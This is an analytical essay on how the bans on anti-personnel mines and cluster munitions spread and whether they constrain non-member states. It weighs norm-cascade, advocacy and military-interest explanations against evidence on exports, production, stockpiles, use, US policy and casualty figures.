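| War in Lebanon, July and August 2006 | Belgian ban; German 1 per cent standard | Norway's invitation, November 2006; British withdrawals, 2007 and 2008 |

Diana, Princess of Wales, was one of the most photographed people in the world, and her visit to Angola drew attention to mine victims among people who had never heard of Protocol II. But Canada had set its deadline three months before the visit, and Austria had already circulated its draft. She died the day before the Oslo conference opened, when delegates already had a nearly complete text and rules that made it hard to weaken. The publicity may have helped persuade some of the governments that signed in December without having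 signed the Brussels declaration in June. It did not persuade the United States, the government that mattered most to the negotiators. Clinton refused to sign less than three weeks after her death.

The Kosovo war led to very little government action for several years, and the rules that eventually followed banned no weapon. The Iraq war seems to have had more influence. Campaigners founded their coalition within eight months of the invasion, and in the Belgian debate Van der Maelen cited the submunitions dropped on Iraq.

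The 2006 war in Lebanon came too late to influence Belgium's law, but the next decisions came soon after it. Norway invited states to talks on a ban three months after the war, and Britain withdrew its "dumb" cluster munitions four months after that. But Britain kept the M85 until May 2008, 21 months after the war, so the war alone was not enough to make it give up all its cluster munitions.

### What did most to change policy

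Exact figures probably influenced governments the least. The campaign began with a single country, Congress acted before the State Department had a worldwide estimate, and no government is known to have changed its mind about the treaty when officials cut some 20 to 40 million mines from the estimated total in 1998. Governments needed to believe that the harm was large and fell on civilians long after wars ended, and a good estimate of 10,000 casualties a year would have supported that belief as well as a bad one of 26,000.

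Visible victims better explain why parliaments took up the issue of mines at all. Visitors to Cambodia could see some of its 35,000 amputees in the street, and surgeons who had treated mine victims had an authority that diplomats lacked. But people who sympathized with the victims still disagreed about what to do. Military experts whom the ICRC consulted in January 1994 acknowledged the suffering but generally agreed that armies needed mines. A government moved by that suffering could choose self-destructing mines, as the United States did.

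Failed technical assurances mattered most at that second stage, and much more for cluster munitions than for mines. The governments in Oslo rejected self-destructing mines without decisive proof that the mechanism failed in the field. Defenders of the M85, however, had based their case on a claim that anyone could test by inspecting the ground after a strike. After deminers in Lebanon found large numbers of unexploded M85s, the Dublin negotiators had good reason to refuse an exclusion that relied on a self-destruct fuse alone.

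## Explanations for the spread of the bans

Mine casualties were probably already falling by 1997, when most governments agreed to give up anti-personnel mines, so the amount of suffering does not explain the timing. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000) reports that all states still regarded the weapon as legal in 1994. Eighteen governments wanted an immediate and total ban in November 1995, and 121 signed one in December 1997. Political scientists disagree about whether these governments had changed their view of mines or were giving up a weapon they no longer needed.

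### Persuasion, a tipping point and a cascade

The best-known model of how such ideas spread comes from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states, and argue that a successful norm passes through three stages.

The process starts with people who care about an issue and try to persuade governments, usually through an organisation. After Henry Dunant saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, for example, he helped found the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. The campaigners against landmines started in a similar way. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, recalls that most governments and armed forces called their aim utopian.

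If the campaigners win over a critical mass of states, the norm cascades, and other governments adopt it quickly even where nobody at home is demanding it. They do so because the early adopters praise those who join and criticise those who refuse, and leaders want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. In the last stage, which many norms never reach, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as they have with the immunity of medical staff in war.

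Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm tips once about a third of all states have adopted it, or at least that it rarely tips earlier. Their main evidence is women's suffrage. Twenty states, about a third of the total, gave women the vote in the eight decades up to 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country had acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict where they will. They also cite landmines as an example of the one-third rule, but they wrote after the treaty was signed, so they already knew how that case had turned out.

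### From 18 governments to 121

The United Nations had 185 members in 1997, so a third was about 62. The May 1997 figure below is from Finnemore and Sikkink, and the 2000 figure is from Rutherford.

| Date | Governments | What they had done | New governments per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | 18 | backed an immediate total ban | |
| May 1996 | more than 40 | declared support for a ban | about 4 |
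| October 1996 | about 50 | declared support for a ban | 2 |
| May 1997 | 60 | declared support for a ban | 1 to 2 |
| June 1997 | 97 | signed the Brussels declaration | 20 or more |
| December 1997 | 121 | signed the treaty | about 5 |
| April 2000 | 138 | signed the treaty | under 1 |

Growth speeds up very sharply at about a third, but that is exactly where the table switches to a different measure. Only governments that signed the Brussels declaration could vote in Oslo, so a government that quietly favoured a ban, or merely wanted a say in the text, had a reason to come forward in June that it had not had in May. Canada's deadline was also only six months away. If pressure had been building gradually towards a tipping point, the pace would probably have picked up beforehand. Instead, it was slowest in the months just before supporters reached a third, even using the UN's lower count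 of 34 for May 1996.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest the date a treaty enters into force as another possible marker of critical mass. The mine treaty entered into force in March 1999, after 40 ratifications and long after most signatories had signed, so their two markers are nearly two years apart. They also write that 124 states ratified the treaty in December 1997, but only three ratified it that month, and the usual count of states that signed is 121 or 122. The error matters a little because signing is much easier for a government than ratifying.

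The cluster munition ban is a fairer test of the model because it came a decade later. In February 2007, 46 states accepted the Oslo declaration. By May, more than 20 others had joined the process, about seven a month, bringing the total to more than a third of the UN's 192 members. Over the following year, growth slowed to between three and four states a month, reaching the 107 that took part fully in Dublin. Only 94 signed the treaty in December 2008. Taking part in talks is a weaker commitment than supporting a ban, so this comparison is rough too, but nothing in it suggests a cascade that began at a third.

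The model's second condition is that some early adopters must be "critical" states, those without which the norm would fail to achieve its purpose. A state that neither made nor used mines would not count. Britain and France counted, and so did South Africa, partly because of Nelson Mandela's moral standing. In February 1997 South Africa announced an immediate ban on using, making, exporting and transporting mines. According to Rutherford, many other African governments then came to support the Ottawa process. South Africa's neighbours had reason to take notice because it had been the continent's main arms producer and had laid mines widely in their countries.

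But the United States, Russia and China were critical states by any reading of the definition, and the treaty went ahead without them. Finnemore and Sikkink answer that a cascade does not need all the critical states. That is true here, but it makes the condition very hard to test, because almost any successful norm will have had the support of some important state. The idea that late joiners were partly following others holds up better than the one-third threshold or the list of critical states.

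### How campaigners changed the argument

Richard Price's 1998 article *Reversing the Gun Sights* looked more closely at how campaigners persuaded others. Price argued that they defined mines as a problem, built networks across borders, linked mines to things governments already considered taboo, and shifted the burden of proof onto anyone who wanted to keep mines.

Before the 1990s, few people outside the armed forces had thought about mines, and Rutherford notes that most of the legal writing on them appeared after the ICBL's founding in 1992. Campaigners presented mines as a humanitarian problem by talking about surgery and farmland. They cited figures from Red Cross hospitals, which needed about 103 units of blood for every 100 mine injuries, compared with 45 for every 100 war wounded in general. This framing allowed refugee agencies, churches and human rights groups to claim a say in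 mine policy, and defence ministries lost much of their control over it.

The network grew before the number of supportive governments did. Goose reported that the number of organisations endorsing a ban had increased from about 60 to more than 350 in the year to November 1995. Such links helped to change South Africa's policy. The country's defence minister, Joe Modise, told Rutherford in 1997 that Norman Schwarzkopf's support for a ban had greatly influenced the South African government's decision. Schwarzkopf had expressed that support in the retired officers' letter to Clinton of April 1996. The letter, which an American veterans' group had paid to print in the *New York Times*, did not change Clinton's policy.

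Price calls the third technique grafting. The laws of war already forbade attacks whose expected harm to civilians was out of proportion to the military gain. An officer who lays a mine cannot weigh the two beforehand, as an artillery officer can at least try to do, because nobody knows who will step on the mine or when. Goose therefore argued that one had to judge mines in the aggregate, and that they failed the test. He also compared them to biological weapons, which the 1972 convention had called "repugnant to the conscience of mankind".

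The campaigners' second legal argument, that mines are indiscriminate, was easier to answer. Robert Sherman of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that no shell, bomb or missile can distinguish a child from a soldier either. But he gave the campaigners most of what they needed by conceding that mines stay dangerous long after a war and injure many civilians as a result.

Shifting the burden of proof depended on publicity. At the CCW conferences the ICBL gave the press a list of "good guy" governments, and the rest had to explain why they were not on it. Opponents of a ban usually gave military reasons while expressing concern for the victims. Rutherford calls this combination incoherent, although one can consistently think a weapon both harmful and necessary. That position is still awkward to defend in front of someone who has lost a leg. The ICBL never denied that mines had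 military uses, but asked whether those uses outweighed the harm. The governments that led the negotiations copied this approach because a long debate about military value would have strengthened the case for moving the talks to the CCW or the Conference on Disarmament.

Rutherford had testified at Leahy's 1994 hearing on mines, so he was not a detached observer. But the cluster munition talks independently support Price's point about the burden of proof, because the draft treaty put that burden on governments that wanted exceptions.

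### Whom the campaigners represented

Supporters made large claims for this way of writing a treaty. In a speech in Oslo in September 1997, Axworthy told campaigners that their involvement was helping to build "a profound democratization of international politics" (quoted in *The Landmine Ban and NGOs*). Human Rights Watch (2011) described civil society as "the driving force" behind the process.

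The legal scholar Kenneth Anderson (2000) rejects such claims in *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*. He argues that nobody had elected the campaign groups, so they could not claim to speak for the world's people or to bring democracy to international law "from below". He doubts that democracy is possible at a global level. In his view, the Ottawa process strengthened an international elite of activists and officials at the expense of local politics, where voters do have a say. Anderson did not oppose the ban itself. In May 1994, while working for Human Rights Watch, he had co-written a draft protocol that would have outlawed all anti-personnel mines.

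The campaigners arguably did not need to represent anyone, because governments adopted the text and national parliaments could refuse to ratify it. Belgium's ban came from its parliament, over the objections of a ministry. In Britain, Labour promised a ban in its 1997 manifesto and then won the election. A 1996 Gallup survey also provides some evidence that the public agreed. It asked people in 21 countries whether they would want their country to sign a treaty banning mines, and majorities said yes in all of them, from 58 per cent in Japan and 60 per cent in the United States to 92 per cent in Denmark.

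The survey is weaker support than it looks, because no such treaty yet existed and the question included no drawbacks. Approval was 83 per cent in Russia and 82 per cent in India, but neither country has joined. Anderson is right that an alliance of campaigners and sympathetic diplomats is not a democratic body, and Axworthy's language was inflated. But this criticism concerns how people described the process, and it gives a democratic country no reason to regard the treaty as imposed on it. It has more force for signatories whose citizens had no real vote.

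### Little to give up

Neorealists hold that states look after their own security in a world without a higher authority and follow norms only when it suits them. On this view, most of the governments that banned mines no longer had much use for them. Rutherford disputes this argument, but some of his own figures support it. In the Middle East, 71 per cent of states opposed the treaty, compared with under 7 per cent (at most two of 35 states) in the Americas, where few governments expected an invasion.

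Goose wrote in 1995 that more than 100 countries held stocks of mines, which leaves 80 or 90 without any. At least about 30 of the 121 signatories must therefore have owned mines, so the simpler explanation that most supporters had none to give up goes too far. Some, like Belgium, owned hundreds of thousands. But countries could own mines without needing them, and Belgium had not used its mines since 1951.

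Military interest explains the timing poorly. The Cold War had ended several years before 1997, and the mines in Belgian depots were no more useful in 1992 than in 1996. Rutherford concludes that neorealism may explain who signed but not how a ban got onto the agenda. He seems to underestimate this concession, because if interests largely decided who signed, then much of the campaign's achievement was getting governments to give up weapons they could spare. That still mattered, because spare weapons can be sold and old mines kill people whether or not the army needed to lay them.

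### Influence for middle-sized powers

The end of the Cold War also gave some governments a chance to lead. Canada had generally followed its NATO allies on arms control, but the mine treaty made it a leader. A Canadian official who worked on the treaty recalled that negotiators had few distractions because there was little else on the arms control agenda at the time. Norway later led on cluster munitions.

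American opposition may have helped the bans spread. Petrova argues that they spread partly because the great powers opposed them. A smaller state gets more credit for joining a treaty that Washington resists than for joining one that Washington wrote. The story also appealed to reporters, and campaigners noticed that the press was covering it as David against Goliath.

This explanation fits the organisers better than the hundred or so governments that followed them, most of which gained no special standing. The end of the Cold War was not necessary for such bans either. Rutherford, in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, compares the mine treaty with the Hague conference of 1899, whose delegates also quickly agreed to ban certain weapons, by majority vote and without many of the major powers.

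### Three states that still valued the weapons

Every explanation predicts that governments with nothing to lose would join the bans, so their joining is not evidence for one explanation over another. The explanations differ in what they predict for governments whose armed forces still wanted the weapon.

| Explanation | What such a government should do |
|---|---|
| Norm cascade | hold out at first, then join when most of its peers have |
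| Advocacy (Price) | give way where campaigners can make ministers justify themselves |
| Military interest | refuse, or insist on an exception |
| Influence | join if it can gain standing by leading |

Belgium acted too early for a cascade to explain its bans. Advocacy, low military interest and the wish to lead explain its 1995 mine ban about equally well. The 2006 cluster munition ban helps more in distinguishing between these explanations, because parliament refused the exemption Belgian industry wanted. Advocacy and the wish to lead explain that refusal better than military interest does, although the later exception for certain anti-tank weapons suggests that military and commercial interests still had some effect.

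Britain endorsed a worldwide mine ban in 1996 but wanted to keep using its own mines until then. David Davis, the Foreign Office minister, said that giving them up would sacrifice the forces' effectiveness "on the altar of political correctness". When Princess Diana called for a ban in Angola in January 1997, one member of the government called her a "loose cannon". Rutherford gives her and the British charities much of the credit for Britain's later change of policy, but the change of government in May is a more obvious cause. The new ministers at first kept a right to use mines in exceptional circumstances but later dropped it. Publicity may have influenced them, as may the draft treaty, which allowed no reservations.

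Britain changed its position in the same month that Finnemore and Sikkink give for the tipping point, so the change looks more like a cause of the rush than a result. The cascade model fits 2008 much better, when Gordon Brown gave up cluster munitions against military advice after his diplomats had become isolated in Dublin. A neorealist would have to say that the weapons had little value, but British defence chiefs were denying this at the time.

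In **the United States**, campaigners had excellent political access. Leahy had taken up the cause after meeting children disabled by mines in Central America, and he credited Bobby Mueller of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation with constantly pushing him. Campaigners won the export moratorium, which required almost no sacrifice, but failed to win a ban, which would have changed how the Army fought. Pressure from peers was about as strong as it could be, since every other NATO member except Turkey supported the treaty, but Clinton still refused to sign. The best explanations are military interest and the fact that a superpower is harder to isolate than a middle-sized ally.

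Finnemore and Sikkink see signs of the norm even in the American position, because officials kept explaining why they needed mines in Korea, and governments have no need to justify a weapon that everyone accepts. These explanations are good evidence that the officials knew other governments disapproved, but much weaker evidence that they shared this disapproval or that it would stop them from using mines in a war.

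## States outside the Mine Ban Treaty

A norm constrains a non-member state only if the state refrains from something it would otherwise have done. Micronesia never lays anti-personnel mines, but this is not evidence of restraint, because it has none.

In 2014 Senator Leahy claimed that almost all the countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty abide by its provisions. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counts 31 countries outside the treaty. A year later there were 35, because Lebanon had joined and five European members had left. Non-members can depart from the treaty's standard by exporting, making, storing or laying mines, and their record differs greatly between these activities.

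The treaty's influence on a non-member is easier to judge by comparing the state's conduct with what it did before 1997 and with what its armed forces wanted to do. Comparing members with non-members is inconclusive because governments chose whether to join, and those that most wanted to keep their mines tended to stay out. Even if a non-member's conduct changed after 1997, the end of the Cold War or the arrival of newer weapons could have been the cause.

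### Exports

Among non-members, exports changed the most. The United States exported mines to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992. But the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which has published a report every year since 1999, did not conclusively document any transfer between states until the United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024. By then, at least nine non-members had formally suspended exports: China, India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Cuba and Vietnam had also said they no longer exported mines.

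Iran's claim to have stopped exporting mines in 1997 is doubtful. Between 2002 and 2004, deminers in Afghanistan reported finding many hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000 along abandoned front lines of the Northern Alliance, an Afghan armed coalition. Nobody has proved who delivered them. In January 2002 Israel seized a shipment off Gaza that included Iranian mines, and in August 2025 the Iranian defence ministry's export centre was advertising two types of anti-personnel mine.

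Forecast International had expected other suppliers to take over the American companies' customers after 1992, but nobody has documented that happening on any scale. This is probably the best evidence that some non-members passed up sales they could have made. But the treaty also removed most of the customers, because its members, who eventually numbered 166, could no longer buy anti-personnel mines. A Chinese or Russian manufacturer had only about 30 possible government buyers left, nearly all with their own stocks. This was a large effect on non-members, but it would have happened even if no official in Moscow or Beijing had come to think mines were wrong.

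The transfer to Ukraine fits this explanation quite well. For 25 years, governments that a major supplier wanted to help had little demand for mines. When Ukraine asked for them during its war, the United States sent them.

### Production

More than 50 states have made anti-personnel mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines lists 36 treaty members that used to make them. Outside the treaty, it counts four states that have stopped production (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States), although the United States has since allowed it again. It still regards 12 other non-members as producers: Armenia, China, Cuba, India, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam.

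The list of 12 includes countries that are not currently making mines, because the campaign removes a country only when its government promises never to produce them again. Singapore is still listed, although its only known manufacturer announced in November 2015 that it had left the business. In 2025 only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing mines.

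The 2026 edition of the report raises the number of producers to 15, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). At least one of the additions, Poland, belonged to the treaty until February 2026, so the increase is weak evidence about the states that never joined.

India and South Korea had both stopped exporting anti-personnel mines but did not give up making them. In August 2020 India announced that it would make more of these mines at home and stop importing them. At the end of 2021 its army reportedly received the first of 700,000 new blast mines, called Nipun, which are to replace a copy of an old American design. India is developing at least two more types.

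South Korea's break in mine production looks more like a gap between orders than a decision to stop. The company Hanwha made about 10,000 self-destructing mines in 2007 and 4,000 in 2011, and officials later reported that no South Korean company had produced any between 2020 and 2023. The defence ministry did not reply when asked again in 2025. By then another company had displayed an artillery shell that scatters anti-personnel mines, and the government's procurement agency planned to start mass production in 2030 or 2031.

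### Stockpiles

In 1999 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines estimated that non-members held about 160 million anti-personnel mines. It now thinks the total may be under 50 million. If non-members had really destroyed the rest, that would be the strongest evidence that the treaty influenced them, because armies rarely scrap weapons they expect to need.

Most of the fall, however, probably comes from a corrected estimate of China's stockpile. The campaign used to estimate that China had 110 million mines. In 2014 China told the campaign that it had "less than" five million, but outsiders do not know whether that figure counts every scatterable mine or only the containers, each of which can hold many. If the 160 million total included the old estimate, the correction explains at least 105 million of the drop. Other mines left the total when the countries that owned them joined the treaty,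 as Ukraine did after 1999 with about 6.8 million.

Some non-members, including China, Russia, Israel and the United States, have destroyed mines, but usually while clearing out obsolete ammunition. Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million. As many as 30 of the 31 states outside the treaty in 2025 had stocks, although Bahrain and Morocco described theirs as small and for training only. Russia still has about 26.5 million mines, Pakistan an estimated six million, India four to five million and the United States three million.

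### Use

The two latest annual reports both list four non-member governments as users of anti-personnel mines: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. Ukraine, a member, also used them. Nobody kept such a list before 1999, so the exact fall in the number of governments laying mines since the early 1990s is unknown.

The count still depends on incidents that researchers often cannot investigate. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their disputed border, where several Thai soldiers had lost a foot or a leg. Both countries belong to the treaty. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and lay on its own side. A British mine expert who studied the images thought the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines still treated the case as an allegation. Researchers often cannot establish even this much inside a war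 zone.

**Russia** has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, including some made as recently as 2021. The campaign describes the resulting contamination as evidence of the most widespread use in decades. Before the invasion, Russia had suspended mine exports and belonged to the CCW's amended Protocol II, but neither of these limits forbids laying mines.

But the norm may have influenced how Russians talk about mines. In 2015 the designers of a new model, the POM-3, claimed that its sensor could distinguish combatants from civilians by their footsteps. The claim is hard to believe, since a farmer can walk like a soldier, but it suggests that the designers felt they had to answer the humanitarian objection.

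**Myanmar's** army has laid mines every year since the campaign's first report. It makes its own, so other countries' export bans do not cut off its supply. Its opponents also use mines, including some captured from the army. The monitoring project Mine Free Myanmar counted more than 60 such captures by armed groups between January 2022 and September 2025.

**Iran and North Korea** reportedly laid mines along their borders. Neither belongs to any treaty that restricts anti-personnel mines, not even the CCW's protocol.

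Measured by the number of states, Leahy's claim holds for mine use, since 27 of the 31 non-members were not laying mines in 2024 and 2025. But most of those 27 were not fighting a war in which they would have wanted to lay them. Israel is a more informative case, because it fought in Gaza and Lebanon during this period and does not appear among the users. Nor do the governments of India and Pakistan, although armed groups laid mines in both countries. This may reflect restraint or the kind of fighting involved. Israel, for example, was mostly attacking and could watch the ground it held with aircraft and drones.

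Counting states also gives Mongolia the same weight as Russia. Leahy's claim was nearly right for exports and for the number of governments that use mines, but only partly right for production. It was wrong for stockpiles, which the treaty bans just as strictly.

### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting the treaty almost every year. In 1997 it passed by 142 votes to none, with 18 abstentions. In 2024 it passed by 173 to one, with Russia voting against and 14 states abstaining. At least nine of the 2024 votes in favour must have come from non-members, since the treaty then had 164 members.

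India, South Korea and the United States have abstained ever since 1997, usually explaining that they share the treaty's humanitarian aims but have their own security needs. China is not on the list of states that abstained in 2024, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. It also has an export moratorium and does not appear among recent users, so its conduct is closer to the treaty's standard than India's or South Korea's. But China has not fought a major war since the treaty opened for signature, so its restraint on use has never required much sacrifice.

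A vote for the resolution may commit a government to little. Singapore voted for it in 2024 and then explained that a blanket ban on mines "may be counterproductive". Still, more than a dozen states that voted for it while outside the treaty later joined, so a favourable vote is sometimes an early sign of a change in policy. States with millions of stockpiled mines nearly always abstain rather than vote no. They seem reluctant to oppose the ban in public, which is some evidence of a norm, but not evidence that the norm affects what their armies do.

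### American policy since 1996

The United States is the best case for studying how a norm affects a major military power, because it has published its landmine policy and changed it often.

| Year | President | Where American forces could use anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Clinton | self-destructing mines anywhere; simple mines only in Korea and for training |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | self-destructing mines anywhere; simple mines not at all after 2010 |
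| 2014 | Obama | Korea only |
| 2020 | Trump | self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | Korea only |
| 2025 | Trump | self-destructing mines anywhere |

Clinton set a conditional goal of joining the treaty in 2006. Bush dropped that goal, and Obama made joining an aim again. According to Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Landmine Policy*, Obama also ruled out further production. The 2020 policy removed Obama's geographic limit and let regional commanders authorise mines that self-destruct within 30 days. Biden reversed that policy on 21 June 2022 and banned development, production, acquisition and export. He promised that outside Korea the United States would not "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits, a phrase from the treaty.

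On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo, published by the Department of War (2025), announcing that President Trump had rescinded Biden's policy. Hegseth called for a new one within 90 days and issued interim rules that took effect at once:

- American forces may use mines anywhere in the world.
- Regional commanders may authorise their use in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances, and need only notify the secretary afterwards.
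- Every mine must self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it.
- The armed forces will destroy only those mines in their stocks that are unsafe or no longer work.

FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* describes this as a return to the policy of 2020.

Since 2004 American policy has followed the president's party. Republicans allowed self-destructing mines everywhere, while Democrats confined them to Korea. The treaty's membership can hardly explain these reversals, since American policy changed twice between December 2017 and March 2025 even though no country joined the treaty in that time. The norm gave a standard to move towards only to those presidents who already wanted to meet it, and it did not bind their successors.

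Through every policy change since 2004, the United States has continued to bar its forces from using what the Pentagon calls persistent mines, those without self-destruct and self-deactivation features. This rule is stricter than the Mine Ban Treaty in one respect, because it also covers antivehicle mines. It also goes beyond the CCW's amended protocol by applying the 30-day limit to hand-laid mines. But the Pentagon had been replacing its older mines with self-destructing ones since the 1970s, long before anyone proposed a ban, so it probably gave up little that it wanted to keep.

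The restriction to Korea is more likely to have been a real sacrifice, but it changed plans and procurement more than it changed what American forces did. Hegseth called mines a "force multiplier" that lets a smaller force hold off a larger one. If he is right, American commanders had to plan without a useful weapon from 2014 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2025. In those years, however, they were mostly fighting insurgents or bombing from the air, and had little need for defensive minefields. American forces had not laid anti-personnel mines on any scale since the 1991 Gulf War, even under presidents who permitted it.

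A possible exception came soon after the latest reversal. The campaign's 2026 report, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, cites visual evidence that American forces "may have used" air-delivered Gator antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. A standard Gator bomb also contains anti-personnel mines, but the quoted wording does not establish that any fell on Iran. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that the United States is "possibly" among the new users, while Human Rights Watch does not list it among them.

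### Casualties since 1999

The 2026 report, published by Human Rights Watch, gives a count of 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, which includes only cases that researchers recorded. This count can't be compared directly with the State Department's early-1990s estimate of 26,000 casualties a year, which was a guess at the worldwide total, though supporters of the treaty often cite the fall from that number.

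The ICRC's register of the mid-1990s is a fairer comparison because it also counted only recorded cases, about 4,900 a year. Recorded casualties have risen since then, although the ICRC register was certainly less complete than today's. The true toll probably fell around the time of the treaty, but nobody can calculate by how much from these records.

The annual figures since 1999 all come from the same project. It had recorded 165,724 casualties by the end of 2024, according to Common Dreams, an average of nearly 6,400 a year. The 2024 figure was close to that average, while the 2025 figure was about 9 per cent above it and the highest since 2020.

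| Recorded casualties | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 | −138 |
| Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 | +587 |
| All other countries | 3,235 | 3,436 | +201 |
| **World** | **6,279** | **6,929** | **+650** |

Syria and Myanmar, neither of which has joined the treaty, account for half of the 2025 casualties. Most of the increase came from Syria. The recorded toll in Myanmar fell, although press coverage attributed the rise largely to new mines there. In the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote the report, said that Syrians were returning home after the fall of the Assad government and walking into explosives left by the war. Syria's 2025 figure therefore reflects weapons that armies and armed groups used there in earlier years.

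The longer trend in Myanmar's landmine casualties is much clearer than the latest change. Burma News International's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor* gives 545 casualties for 2022 and 1,003 for 2023. The number nearly quadrupled from 2022 to 2024. The true toll is probably higher because many cases go unreported.

The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) shows the size of that problem. When it appeared in June, researchers had found 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025. Five months later they had found 1,891. The cases added in Myanmar alone outnumber the whole increase in the world total between 2024 and 2025, so that 10 per cent rise could easily come from changes in recording. Ukraine's figure of 293 in 2024 is also suspiciously low for such a heavily mined country. Armies at war seldom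 publish how their soldiers were hurt, so most of the missing cases may be military.

Gaps in the records also affect the proportions that campaigners quote. Human Rights Watch reports that civilians made up at least 84 per cent of all recorded casualties in 2025, or 5,078 people, but this is 73 per cent of the 6,929 recorded casualties. The 84 per cent figure makes sense if it excludes about 880 people whose status was not recorded, as the previous year's report did. Children made up half of the roughly 3,400 civilian casualties whose age was known.

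The casualty total covers mines and every kind of unexploded shell and bomb, including weapons that governments did not lay. In 2024, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, about a quarter of the total. That was three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011, which is consistent with the heavy use by Russia and Myanmar. Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties. Most of these mines are made by armed groups, which cannot join the treaty.

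## States outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 members, about 50 fewer than the Mine Ban Treaty has after five withdrawals. Another 12 states have signed the convention but not ratified it, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) includes them in its figure of 124 member countries.

The convention has almost stopped gaining members. According to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, the annual survey by campaigners at the Cluster Munition Coalition, 40 states ratified before the convention took effect in August 2010, 46 in the next five years and ten in the five after that. Since then, Nigeria has been the only signatory to ratify, though South Sudan and Vanuatu have joined without signing first. Cyprus has signed but says it cannot ratify until it resolves "the special security situation on the island".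 Lithuania left in March 2025. Of the six NATO countries that share a land border with Russia, only Norway is now party to the convention.

Some governments had preferred to deal with cluster munitions in the CCW, but its members failed to agree on a protocol in 2011. The coalition says the protocol would have legitimised the weapons.

### Who still makes them

Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest survey, lists 18 states that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so. They are Brazil, China, Egypt, Greece, India, Iran, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan, Poland, Romania, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States. None is a party to the convention. Like the campaigners' list of mine producers, this list includes states that are not currently making the weapons.

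The coalition found evidence of new production in nine of the 18 states, up from four a year earlier. Russia was not among those four, although it had been firing cluster munitions for three years. The rise therefore probably reflects better information as well as more production.

Another 18 states, all of them members of the convention except Argentina, used to make cluster munitions and have stopped. The convention has therefore coincided with an end to production among its members, but almost no government outside it has given up the option of making them.

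### Investors and Textron

Some companies in states outside the convention have stopped making cluster munitions, partly because of investors. At least 38 members and signatories interpret Article 1's ban on assistance as covering investment in manufacturers, and 11 members have passed laws that expressly prohibit such investment, starting with Belgium in 2007. Germany, Japan and Sweden interpret the article more narrowly. But government pension funds in seven countries, including Sweden, have sold shares in producers or refused to buy them.

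A Belgian law can make it harder for a company in Singapore to raise money in Belgium, even though it cannot forbid the company to make a weapon. Singapore Technologies Engineering, Singapore's only manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2015. Its president explained that "we often get asked by the investment community" about them. The coalition thinks similar questions contributed to the same decision by Elbit Systems in Israel and by Lockheed Martin, Orbital ATK and Textron in the United States.

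Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, formally ended production in 2016. It made the CBU-105, an aircraft bomb whose submunitions use sensors to search for vehicles. The American government had not budgeted for new cluster munitions since 2007, the year before the convention was adopted. Textron must therefore have depended largely on foreign customers, and it had lost many of those too. The coalition names 30 countries, plus Taiwan, that received American cluster munitions, and 14 of them have now joined the convention.

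Stigma therefore contributed to the fall in orders. The convention cannot explain why the Pentagon stopped buying in 2007, but it helps explain why Textron could not replace those orders with sales to allies. The lack of orders still seems to have mattered more than investors' questions, because a company gives up a nearly idle production line much more easily than a busy one. The Singaporean case is better evidence of investor pressure, since the company itself gave that reason.

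Investors helped to end one Israeli company's production of cluster munitions, but Israel has since agreed to make them for the United States. Elbit bought the country's last manufacturer in 2018 and confirmed two years later that it had stopped making the M999, an artillery shell with submunitions, along with "all other munitions that are prohibited" by the convention. The US Army then chose the M999 design to replace some of its old shells. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to produce cluster munitions for the US Department of Defense, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). The contract is probably for this shell, though it is unclear whether Elbit has any role.

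Divestment by pension funds has even less influence over state-owned manufacturers than over private ones. Myanmar makes its cluster bombs in state-owned factories, according to DVB's *Cluster Munition Monitor highlights Myanmar bombing campaigns and Thai border conflict* (2026), and these factories do not need investment from Norwegian pension funds.

### American policy and the war in Ukraine

For some years the United States moved closer to the convention's standard without accepting it. It bought no new cluster munitions, and in 2015 it began producing a warhead to replace the M26 rocket. The new warhead scatters 160,000 tungsten fragments over a wide area and contains no submunitions, so it leaves no duds. But the United States kept its existing cluster munitions, which it had reported in 2011 as numbering more than six million.

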